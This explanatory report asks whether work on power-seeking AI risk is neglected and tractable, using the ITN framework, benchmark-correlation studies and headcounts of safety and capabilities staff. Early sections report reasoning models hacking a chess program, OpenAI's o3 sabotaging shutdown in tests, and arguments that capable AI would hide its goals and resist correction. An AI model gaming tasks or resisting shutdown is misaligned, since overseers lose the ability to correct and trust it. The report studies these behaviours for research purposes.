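# Work on reducing power-seeking AI risk: is it neglected, is it tractable, and how does the field compare in size with AI capabilities work?

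## The claim and the framework behind it

Power-seeking AI risk is the risk that AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend gain and keep power at humanity's expense. Some people whose job is to compare world problems think more people should work on reducing this risk. They argue that the danger is large, that the work is neglected (it gets few people and little money for its importance), and that it is tractable (more work would reduce the risk). The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, made this case at length in 2025 in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

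The worry starts with how developers make AI models. They train a model on large amounts of data and reward or penalise its outputs, rather than writing in its goals line by line, and sometimes get behaviour they didn't intend. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal instruction but not its intent. When researchers asked some reasoning models to win at chess, the models hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system picks up a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One AI was trained to win a simple video-game race in which there was always a coin along the way. When the coin appeared off the shortest route, the AI veered towards it and sometimes lost. Here, having a "goal" means only that a system models outcomes, works out how to reach them and takes steps to do so.

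An AI system might seek power because some intermediate steps help with nearly any long-term goal. A system will probably not reach its goal if someone switches it off or changes that goal, and it is more likely to succeed with more money, computing power and influence. So a capable system with almost any long-term goal has reason to preserve itself, protect its goal from change and acquire resources. If people would try to correct a system whose goals they disliked, it also has reason to hide those goals or remove people's ability to interfere. 80,000 Hours expects the danger to come from systems that combine long-term goals, a good understanding of their own situation, and abilities well beyond those of 2025 systems. As early evidence, it cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged attempts to shut it down, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the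 shutdown, though it calls such incidents suggestive and relatively minor.

Some researchers question this reasoning. Richard Ngo has pointed out that power is worth seeking only for large-scale or long-term goals, and it is unclear whether AI systems will have such goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training does not reward a model for secret plots that do nothing for its performance, though they still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI supplied much of the argument above, asked reviewers for the probability that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

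### Neglected and tractable as a fifth premise

80,000 Hours breaks its argument into five claims:

1. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
2. Such systems may be inclined to seek power and to aim at disempowering humanity.
3. They could succeed, and their success would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future.
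4. People might create them without enough safeguards, despite the risks.
5. Work on the problem is tractable and neglected.

The first four claims are about how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and the fifth is about what people are already doing and whether more of it would help. The conclusion needs the fifth claim as well as the first four, because 80,000 Hours uses "pressing" to mean roughly that an additional person could do a lot of good by working on the problem. Someone could accept claims 1 to 4 and still sensibly choose other work, either because enough competent people were already working on the problem or because nothing they could do themselves would make a difference.

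The fifth claim has less support than the others. On neglect, 80,000 Hours guesses that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, not all of them on power-seeking, and compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with around 3,000 to 4,000 employees. It adds that 70% of respondents in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The same survey counts against tractability, because most respondents rated alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend) as harder or much harder than other problems in AI. 80,000 Hours reports that some people think progress is virtually impossible without stopping all AI development, but it responds that many experts see promising approaches, and it lists many of these.

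Benjamin Hilton made an earlier version of the claim in the organisation's 2022 profile of existential risks from AI, whose contents list gives "We can tackle these risks" and "This work is extremely neglected" as separate reasons. He estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500. He used AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff, and judged what proportion of each organisation's listed employees did such work. He excluded people still training for the field and his own time spent writing the profile. He called the problem "moderately tractable" and said he was highly uncertain.

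The new profile also covers a somewhat different subject. Qureshi (2025) explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* that the 2022 article treated power-seeking as the main concern but did not focus entirely on it. Hilton's figure of 300 is therefore a count of people working on existential risk from AI in general, and the number working on power-seeking in 2022 was presumably smaller.

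### The three ratios

The terms "neglected" and "tractable" come from the ITN framework, which stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014. 80,000 Hours adopted the mathematical version and explained it in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which uses "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability.

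What a person choosing between problems wants to know is how much good one more unit of resources would do. That is the marginal value of the resources: the good done by the next person or dollar, as opposed to the average good done by all those already at work. It is hard to estimate in one step, so the formula splits it into three ratios:

- **Importance** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
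- **Tractability** = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three ratios gives the good done per extra person or dollar, because the other terms cancel. "Percentage of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, and "percentage increase in resources" is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third.

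Suppose, for example, that a country loses 100,000 years of healthy life to a disease each year, and 200 people work on it full time. Solving 1% of the problem would save 1,000 healthy years annually, so importance is 1,000 years per percent solved. If a 10% larger workforce would solve a further 1% of the problem, tractability is 0.1% of the problem per 1% increase in staff. Adding one person to a staff of 200 is a 0.5% increase, which is the neglectedness term. The extra person would therefore save 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 healthy years each year.

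If 20,000 people worked on the same disease and the other two ratios stayed the same, one recruit would enlarge the workforce by 0.005%, and the product would fall to half a healthy year. With a workforce a hundred times larger, the next person would add a hundredth as much. This holds only if the tractability ratio stays constant as a field grows, an assumption about diminishing returns that people dispute.

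Owen Cotton-Barratt, in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, presented the same decomposition with derivatives. Write V for value, S for the share of the problem solved and W for the total work going into it. Then

dV/dW = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ dW/W) × (1/W).

The last term is one divided by the amount of work already under way. Cotton-Barratt preferred to call it "uncrowdedness", because people also use "neglectedness" to mean that an area ought to get more resources. A field can be tiny without deserving more resources, as with perpetual motion machines, his example of a problem that fails on tractability. In the survey cited in the 80,000 Hours profile, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority. This is evidence that researchers think the field *should* be larger, but it doesn't measure how large the field is.

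In ordinary speech, "tractability" means something like "progress per dollar", but that meaning would make the third ratio redundant here. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses "absolute tractability" for the share of a problem solved by each additional dollar, which equals tractability multiplied by neglectedness. Claim 5 in the 80,000 Hours argument, taken as a whole, is about that product, while claims 1 to 4 are mostly about importance.

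In practice, 80,000 Hours measures tractability by asking what share of the remaining problem would disappear if the resources doubled. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which announced this definition, says a doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Because a doubling is a large increase, dividing its effect by 100 gives only a rough value for a 1% increase. If each successive doubling solved the same share of the problem, say 10%, the first 1% of extra resources would solve about 0.14% of it, not 0.1%.

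For a catastrophe that either happens or does not, the framework interprets "share of the problem solved" as expected value: a 10% chance of solving everything counts the same as a certain reduction of 10%. Solving 1% of the problem therefore means removing 1% of the probability. Hilton's overall guess in 2022 was a chance of around 10% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. At that figure, solving 1% of the problem would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points. "Moderately tractable" does not correspond to any particular share, which makes it the least precise part of the argument. 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, since it has to be forecast, while neglectedness can be counted.

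### Three questions about size

People who call AI safety neglected often mean that the field is small in absolute terms, that it is small compared with the effort to make AI more capable, or that one more person or dollar would do a great deal of good. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

The neglectedness ratio depends only on absolute size. 80,000 Hours scores it on a scale where a tenfold increase in size lowers the score by two points, so a problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points, one with 1,000 gets 6, and one with 10,000 gets 4. It also scores annual spending and uses the lower of the two scores. Hilton's 300 people would score about 7, and the $50 million he thought had gone into reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020 would score about 6.6, so the spending score would apply.

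Growth in the field lowers the neglectedness term. One recruit enlarges a field of 300 by 0.33%, but a field of 3,000 (one reading of "a few thousand") by 0.03%. If both numbers counted the same kind of work, the term would have fallen by a factor of ten between the two profiles. They probably do not, but even a roughly similar fall matters for an argument that relies on neglectedness. A tenfold fall is two points on the scale, though, and 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems differ by four points or more. An importance score could easily outweigh a two-point difference.

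Spending on AI capabilities does not appear in the formula. The argument still often includes the comparison, and Hilton made it in the same sentence as his $50 million figure, saying that billions were going to capabilities. In a footnote, he gave a range of $1 billion to $340 billion a year and said that even the low end would be around 100 times the spending on risk reduction, though it is 20 times $50 million. The neglectedness term depends on how much one more person would enlarge the safety field, not on the ratio between safety and capabilities. Suppose 10 people work on safety and 20 on capabilities. An eleventh safety worker would enlarge the field by 10%. If the numbers were 10,000 and a million, safety would be far more outnumbered, but one more person would enlarge the field by only 0.01%.

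The comparison can still be relevant. Heavy investment in capabilities could bring dangerous systems sooner, which may raise the risk. It could also shorten the time safety researchers have, so that adding a given number of them may solve a smaller share of the problem. These effects belong under importance and tractability, and they need to be argued for there, because a ratio of 20 to 1 or 1,000 to 1 does not establish them.

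The product of all three factors estimates how much good one more person would do, and a small headcount settles only one of them. Even a high estimate would not determine how large the field should eventually be. Cotton-Barratt illustrated the difference with two deposits of gold, one small and easy to dig, the other large and harder. The first digger should go to the small deposit, but the next ten should go to the large one because the first will already have taken most of the easy gold. The marginal question is usually the right one for an individual or a small group, but usually not for a society deciding on its total effort.

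All of this assumes that the three ratios describe the same problem. 80,000 Hours warns that using one definition for scale and another for neglectedness will make the result wrong, and that anyone who wants to make a problem look more or less pressing can do so by changing its definition. In the case of AI, combining the importance of every serious harm with the number of people who study only power-seeking would overstate the value of the next recruit. The opposite mismatch, combining the importance of power-seeking alone with the number of people in all of AI safety, would understate it.

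## Which work counts as safety and which as capabilities

The size of the field depends on what counts as "AI safety", a term people use for at least three nested bodies of work. The narrowest covers only power-seeking, meaning research and policy aimed at systems that might pursue unintended goals against human control. Testing whether a model resists shutdown is one example.

The broad count includes technical and policy work on catastrophic harm from AI, whatever the cause. It adds people who try to stop terrorists from using a model to design a pathogen, and people who work on the risk of AI systems secretly loyal to one person or a small group, which 80,000 Hours treats separately from power-seeking. The widest count covers everything called AI safety, so only it includes work such as keeping a chatbot from insulting customers, along with other work on reliability, fairness and content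 moderation.

"Capabilities" can also be defined narrowly or broadly. The narrowest definition covers research and engineering on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, at the few companies that train them. A wider definition includes all machine-learning research, much of which, such as a university group's work on better weather forecasts, has little to do with whether general-purpose systems become dangerous. It also includes most technical safety research, which must be subtracted for a fair comparison. The widest definition adds the construction of data centres. Much of the money goes there, but it is hard to assign because the same building can train new models, answer users' queries and run safety experiments.

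The ratio of capabilities workers to safety workers can change enormously with the definitions used. In an invented example, 1 person counts as a safety worker under the narrow definition, 5 under the broad one and 25 under the widest, while 50 people work on frontier models and 1,000 in all of machine learning. The ratio could then correctly be given as anything between 2 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, depending on the definitions chosen.

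### Hard cases

Much work could count as either safety or capabilities, depending on whether one classifies it by its purpose or its effect. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. 80,000 Hours lists RLHF among the ways to give AI systems safe goals, but in a footnote also offers it as a possible example of safety work that makes systems more capable in general. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020, which he did as alignment research. But an engineer who now uses RLHF to make a chatbot more pleasant is doing product development, and it would be odd to include both that work and Christiano's in the narrow count.

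Interpretability, the study of how a trained model's internal workings produce its behaviour, might reveal goals that a system conceals, which would make it central to work on power-seeking. It can also show developers why a model fails. According to *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, such tools will speed up development and possibly worsen races between developers. Some interpretability work serves other purposes, such as explaining to an applicant why a bank's model refused a loan, and belongs only in the widest count of safety work.

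Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs crafted to make a system fail. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected rival arguments about whether it is distinct from capability. The argument that it is distinct compares it to tolerance for poison, which doesn't make a person more intelligent. The argument against is that a self-driving car that copes with strange inputs is a better car. They called both kinds of argument dubious and tried to replace them with measurements.

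Safeguards against misuse, such as filters and training that makes a model refuse to help with weapons, clearly fit the broad count but fit the narrow one poorly, because the dangerous intention is the user's, not the model's. However, a monitor that detects a user asking for malicious code may also detect a model writing it unasked. Companies also have commercial reasons to build these safeguards, since scandals make a product harder to sell.

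The same difficulty arises with the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. 80,000 Hours includes information security in technical safety because it can prevent people from stealing a model by copying its weights, and can stop a dangerous system from escaping. But a company would protect such an expensive asset anyway, so counting its whole security department as safety staff would overstate the field's size.

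A government institute that tests models for several kinds of serious harm, such as the UK AI Security Institute, belongs in the broad count as a whole, but only its teams that test for behaviour such as sabotage or evading oversight belong in the narrow one. Testing may also help capabilities work, since a good measure of what models cannot yet do gives developers a target. 80,000 Hours mentions that Beth Barnes, founder of the testing nonprofit METR, has discussed the argument that evaluation work could be risky.

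Safety and capabilities work are hardest to tell apart when AI systems do alignment research themselves. 80,000 Hours supports using AI for safety as part of a strategy of developing protective technologies faster than general capabilities. But someone first has to build a model that is good at research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises the worry that the same weaknesses hold back safety research and AI development: models judge evidence poorly, handle messy conceptual questions badly and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer. Fixing any of these would probably speed up both. Headcounts also miss this work, because an AI system doing the job of ten alignment researchers shows up only as spending on computing.

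### The safetywashing study

In a study published at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, Ren and colleagues asked whether AI safety benchmarks (standard tests with a score) measure anything besides capability. Many of the researchers were at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They used the term "safetywashing" for passing off capability gains as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on twelve capability benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they had a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis then gave PC₁, the direction in which the models differed most, and each model's position along it served as its capability score:

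capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models. Ren and colleagues scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculated the rank correlation between the models' safety and capability scores. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark near that level tracks capability about as closely as another capability benchmark would. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low.

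| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI (power score) | −46.1% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of social bias | BBQ Ambiguous; CrowS-Pairs; Discrim-Eval | −37.3%; 28.5%; 33.2% |
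| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Robustness to misleading or altered text | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%; 65.5%; 45.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | Human-written; TAP; GCG | −31.4%; −42.8%; −28.4% |
| Lack of weapons-related knowledge | WMDP biology; chemistry; cybersecurity | −87.5%; −81.1%; −86.0% |

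Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Among the adversarial robustness benchmarks, the older text tests correlated with capability but the jailbreak tests did not, although people had made much the same arguments for both.

The results also depended on the metric. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In language models, one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

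Some of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, and the benchmarks listed for it are sets of hard questions that researchers use in experiments. A model's score on those questions doesn't measure how well anyone could supervise it, so a high correlation with capabilities doesn't show that oversight research is capabilities research. The weapons result is nearly guaranteed, because more knowledge means a lower score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 might rate as less safe than its GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 could produce weapon designs that GPT-2 could not.

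The study compared models, not research projects. Even if stronger models do better on TruthfulQA, work on truthfulness may not make models stronger. Ren and colleagues concluded instead that researchers should leave aside problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that will remain. They left out interpretability because it lacked established benchmarks, and their method doesn't apply to weight security or government testing.

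*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a shorter account of the same results, adds that correlations can change. TruthfulQA scores had seemed less correlated with capability among weaker models, and the correlation for sycophancy might also rise as models improve. The paper limits its criticism to benchmarks that researchers try to score well on, not diagnostic tests of whether a model has reached some threshold. One reader objected that it refers to a benchmark's "slope" without defining the term. The reader wanted the paper to report directly how much scores vary between models, because a high correlation gives a company little to boast about if the scores barely differ.

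Two later tests support part of the finding and complicate the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these for their main comparisons. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so scores tended to fall as capability rose. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests behaved differently, and models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of needless refusal. The results held for models released before and after October 2024. But benchmarks that used an AI system as judge resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did, which suggests that some correlations reflect a test's format and not its content.

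*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general-knowledge test when safe and unsafe records counted equally, but at only 0.16 when only the safe records counted. For the first nine models tested, the correlation on safe records alone had been 0.85. A correlation from a few models can therefore be badly misleading, and even 26 models is a small sample when several come from the same developers.

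### When safety research speeds up capabilities

Benchmark correlations don't show whether safety research itself brings powerful AI closer. According to *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, advances in safety and alignment almost always do. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, which could attract investment. A tool that explains a model's failures could help engineers fix them. Even a perfectly truthful AI could answer questions for someone building an unsafe one.

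The most concrete argument over the size of this effect is about RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic said that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added something like $10 billion in AI investment. Christiano replied that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. He said people had underestimated language models and would soon have found that out anyway.

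He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Both estimates rest on only rough reasoning about investment, but they are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. The critic also noticed that defenders of RLHF had been inconsistent, saying both that their work mattered because others might not do it and that it did little harm because others would have done it anyway.

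The argument that such work is harmful on balance is roughly that companies already want models that follow instructions, so they would develop many of these methods without help from people worried about catastrophe. On this view, extra effort brings the safety benefit a little sooner, but also brings more capable systems sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them. 80,000 Hours takes this concern seriously for some technical work but not for all of it.

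A project that advances both safety and capabilities can do net good or net harm. Suppose it does safety work that would otherwise have taken the field *s* weeks, and brings dangerous systems *c* weeks closer. Losing a week before those systems arrive is worse than losing a week of the field's output, because governments and everyone else lose that week too. If it is *k* times as bad, the project does net harm when *k* × *c* is greater than *s*. With *k* at 5, an acceleration of one week cancels five weeks of safety progress. Nobody has measured *s* or *k* for RLHF, so a firm verdict either way seems premature.

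Safety research could also do harm without making any model more capable. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that a cleaning robot which occasionally kills babies would not be profitable. Research that removes such visible failures could get a system onto the market while a rarer and much larger danger remains. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that safety work takes computing power and time, and that investors may prefer careless companies that skip it, which then pull ahead. This argument and the complaint about RLHF can both be right, but probably not about the same method, because a method that makes a product better should help the careful company that adopts it, while one that only uses up resources is unlikely to attract much investment to AI.

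The usual reply is that a safety method is only valuable if it works on useful systems. Developers will not adopt a technique that ruins their product, and testing a technique only on weak models may not show how well it works on strong ones. For example, Christiano admitted that he had wrongly expected some methods of supervising AI, such as debate between models, to start working on systems about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* goes further and presents alignment as a competitive advantage, which would encourage companies to adopt it even if no rule required it.

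Ren and colleagues also accept part of this. Their ideal is a training technique that makes safety improve as models grow, so that researchers can move on to something else. The reply shows that overlap with capabilities does not prove that work is harmful. But it gives no reason to count every improvement in usefulness as safety work, and relabeling a product team as a safety team does not make the field larger.

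Whether a project counts as safety or capabilities work can therefore depend on whether it is classified by purpose or by effect, and for most projects only the purpose is on record. From here on, each count comes with the definition used. The definitions of safety are narrow, broad and widest, and those of capabilities are frontier research, all machine learning and data-centre construction.

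## How many people work on each side

Stephen McAleese, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, has made probably the most detailed public count of the AI safety field. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical safety research and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Two people working half time count as one FTE. In September 2025 he raised the estimates to about 600 and 500 (McAleese 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*), which brought his total for the field from about 400 to 1,100 in three years.

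### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed every organisation he could find that worked on AI safety. For each one, he made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), based on its team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people connected with them. The technical list has about 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with a total of 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has 49 organisations, with a total of 500 FTEs.

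About three quarters of the technical groups have ten FTEs or fewer, and many of those are one professor's research group. The largest are the UK AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. The field is also young, with 40% of technical FTEs (243 of 604) working at organisations founded in 2023 or later.

McAleese's count most closely fits the broad definition of AI safety, and it can't be narrowed to work on power-seeking. He sorted the technical groups by topic, but the topics don't separate work on power-seeking from other safety work. He put only 11 FTEs under AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, but people at many other organisations also study control. The three groups he listed under evaluations have 100 FTEs, and they test for misuse as well as for unintended goals. The non-technical list is even less specific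 to power-seeking. Its largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and it gives 15 each to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the social effects of AI in general.

Readers found several problems with the list. One noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese said this was a mistake, and the corrected list has Apart once, with 30. The correction removes 20 FTEs, which makes little difference to the total.

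The backdating of staff numbers matters more, at least for estimates of past years. McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of safety staff, so his model counts 30 people at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010 onwards. A reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world then did research on existential risk from AI. The model gave about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high. The assumption does not change the 2025 total, but it inflates the early years and so makes the field's growth look slower than it was.

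Another reader suspected a large undercount. McAleese's 2022 estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, but his 2025 version raised it to more than 100. If each update adds people left out of the previous one, the current count is probably too low as well. The reader estimated that the true figure was 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations, which supports the reader's point. But he had also changed how he estimated early staff numbers. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person. Changing that assumption raises the older figures without identifying anyone new, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they first appear.

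80,000 Hours has a different reason for thinking 1,100 is too low: McAleese included only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It doesn't explain how it reached its own guess of "a few thousand people". McAleese raised a similar possibility in a 2024 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he said he suspected that safety work in universities had grown faster than the staff of new organisations.

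"A few thousand" can be right only if the list leaves out many people. Doubling the technical count, the largest increase that McAleese's reader suggested, brings the total to about 1,700. To reach 3,000, another 1,300 people would have to be doing this work in universities, companies and governments without appearing on the list. That seems possible, particularly if the companies that train frontier models employ many more safety staff than McAleese thought.

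### Safety staff at the large laboratories

McAleese's estimates for the AI companies are the least convincing part of his list. He estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on technical safety, OpenAI 15 and Anthropic 40, a total of 85. He did not list Elon Musk's company xAI. One reader was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese said he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by looking at research agendas and publications. He accepted that he might be underestimating companies that were growing quickly, and that many employees might do safety work only part-time.

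A much higher figure appeared on 18 March 2026 in Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). The companies had declined to give Olson staff numbers, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. According to the syndicated copy in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies have an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so the safety staff make up at most 3.4% of them.

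Glass.ai used nearly the widest definition of safety. It counted people who work on security or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, as well as temporary "fellows" and participants in bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so 3.4% is not strictly a share of the workforce.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, though again none of them offered another number. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, not of a single department. The companies have an interest in a higher figure, but they may still be right. Glass.ai tried to include engineers with generic job titles, but a search of public profiles cannot show how much of their time they spend on safety.

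Suppose Olson's number replaces McAleese's entries for the laboratories. The technical total becomes

604 − 85 + 373 = 892,

an increase of 48%. Adding the 500 non-technical FTEs gives 1,392 people in the whole field, up 26% from 1,104. Changing the Anthropic entry alone, from 40 to 119, would bring the technical total to 683.

The new total of 892 mixes two dates and two definitions, so it is not a correction of 604. The two counts are six months apart, but hiring probably explains only a little of the difference. If Anthropic's safety staff had grown as fast as the company, about 2.4 times a year, 40 people would have become about 62 by March 2026, far short of 119. Most of the rest presumably comes from the wider definition, or from people McAleese missed. Some people may also be counted twice, since McAleese's non-technical list already had 20 policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind,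 and Glass.ai may have included some of them.

The substitution does show how much the total depends on these four companies. Each additional 1% of their staff counted as safety workers adds about 110 people. If the true share were 10%, McAleese's total would rise to about 2,100, close to the 80,000 Hours estimate. So disagreement about who counts as safety staff at these companies could explain most of the gap between "about 1,100" and "a few thousand".

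Reorganisations make the laboratories harder still to count. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that the team lasted less than a year before its leaders stepped down and OpenAI disbanded it, and that OpenAI never gave it the promised resources. In August of that year, Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

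Disbanded teams and departures affect a headcount in different ways. When a company dissolves a team, the team disappears from its website, but some members may continue the same research in another group. Others may move to product work and keep "alignment" in their online profiles for months. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a safety team elsewhere lowers OpenAI's count but not the field's total. McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI dates from after the disbanding and the departures, so it already accounts for them. A company's announcement of a large safety team is poor evidence of how many safety staff it will have a year later.

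### Capabilities staff

The companies do not publish how many people they employ on capabilities research, so the available figures are for total staff. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, collects these from company statements and press reports. It warns that they are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's figure includes support staff, while Google's covers the main AI division and may leave out support staff elsewhere in the company. According to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff in 2025, but far fewer than Google DeepMind. The estimate of more than 11,000 people at four companies in March 2026 fits with this.

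Many of the 11,000 work in sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the jobs the companies advertised in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research roles made up 12% and 7%, respectively. Existing staff may well include a larger share of researchers, since advertised jobs show only whom a company wants to hire next. The research figures also leave out many engineers who make models more capable and belong in even the narrowest count of capabilities workers.

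The ratio inside the companies therefore depends on what share of employees work on developing models, which is unknown. If everyone who is not on Olson's list counts as a capabilities worker, the ratio of capabilities workers to safety workers is about 28 to 1. If half of the 11,000 employees work on developing models, including all 373 safety staff, the ratio is about 14 to 1. If a quarter do, it is about 6 to 1. The half and the quarter are illustrative guesses, but 28 to 1 is certainly too high, because it counts salespeople and accountants as capabilities workers.

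Many more people work in machine learning as a whole. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks "AI authors and inventors", a category based on publications and patents. The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* (2026) gives the report's figures for 2025: 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The ranking probably leaves out many researchers in China, since the same report puts China first in the number of AI publications. The world total must therefore be considerably higher than the 319,500 in these three countries. These figures are not full-time equivalents, because a person can appear on an AI paper or patent while spending most of the year on something else.

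The broadest figure comes from interface, a European think tank, which used data on more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide to study how they move between countries. That number excludes people working inside China, and it presumably includes many engineers who use existing models but don't help make new ones.

The next table compares these three numbers with McAleese's technical count, his total, and 3,000 people, which is one reading of "a few thousand". Each cell gives the number of people working on capabilities for each person working on safety.

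| Capabilities count | 604 technical FTEs | About 1,100 in total | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 11,000 employees of four laboratories, March 2026 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| 319,500 AI authors and inventors in three countries, 2025 | 530 | 290 | 110 |
| 1.6 million technical AI professionals outside China | 2,650 | 1,450 | 530 |

The capabilities figures still include some safety researchers, but removing them would barely change any of the ratios. The two lower rows cover technical people and have no equivalent of McAleese's policy staff and campaigners, so the first column is the fairest comparison for them.

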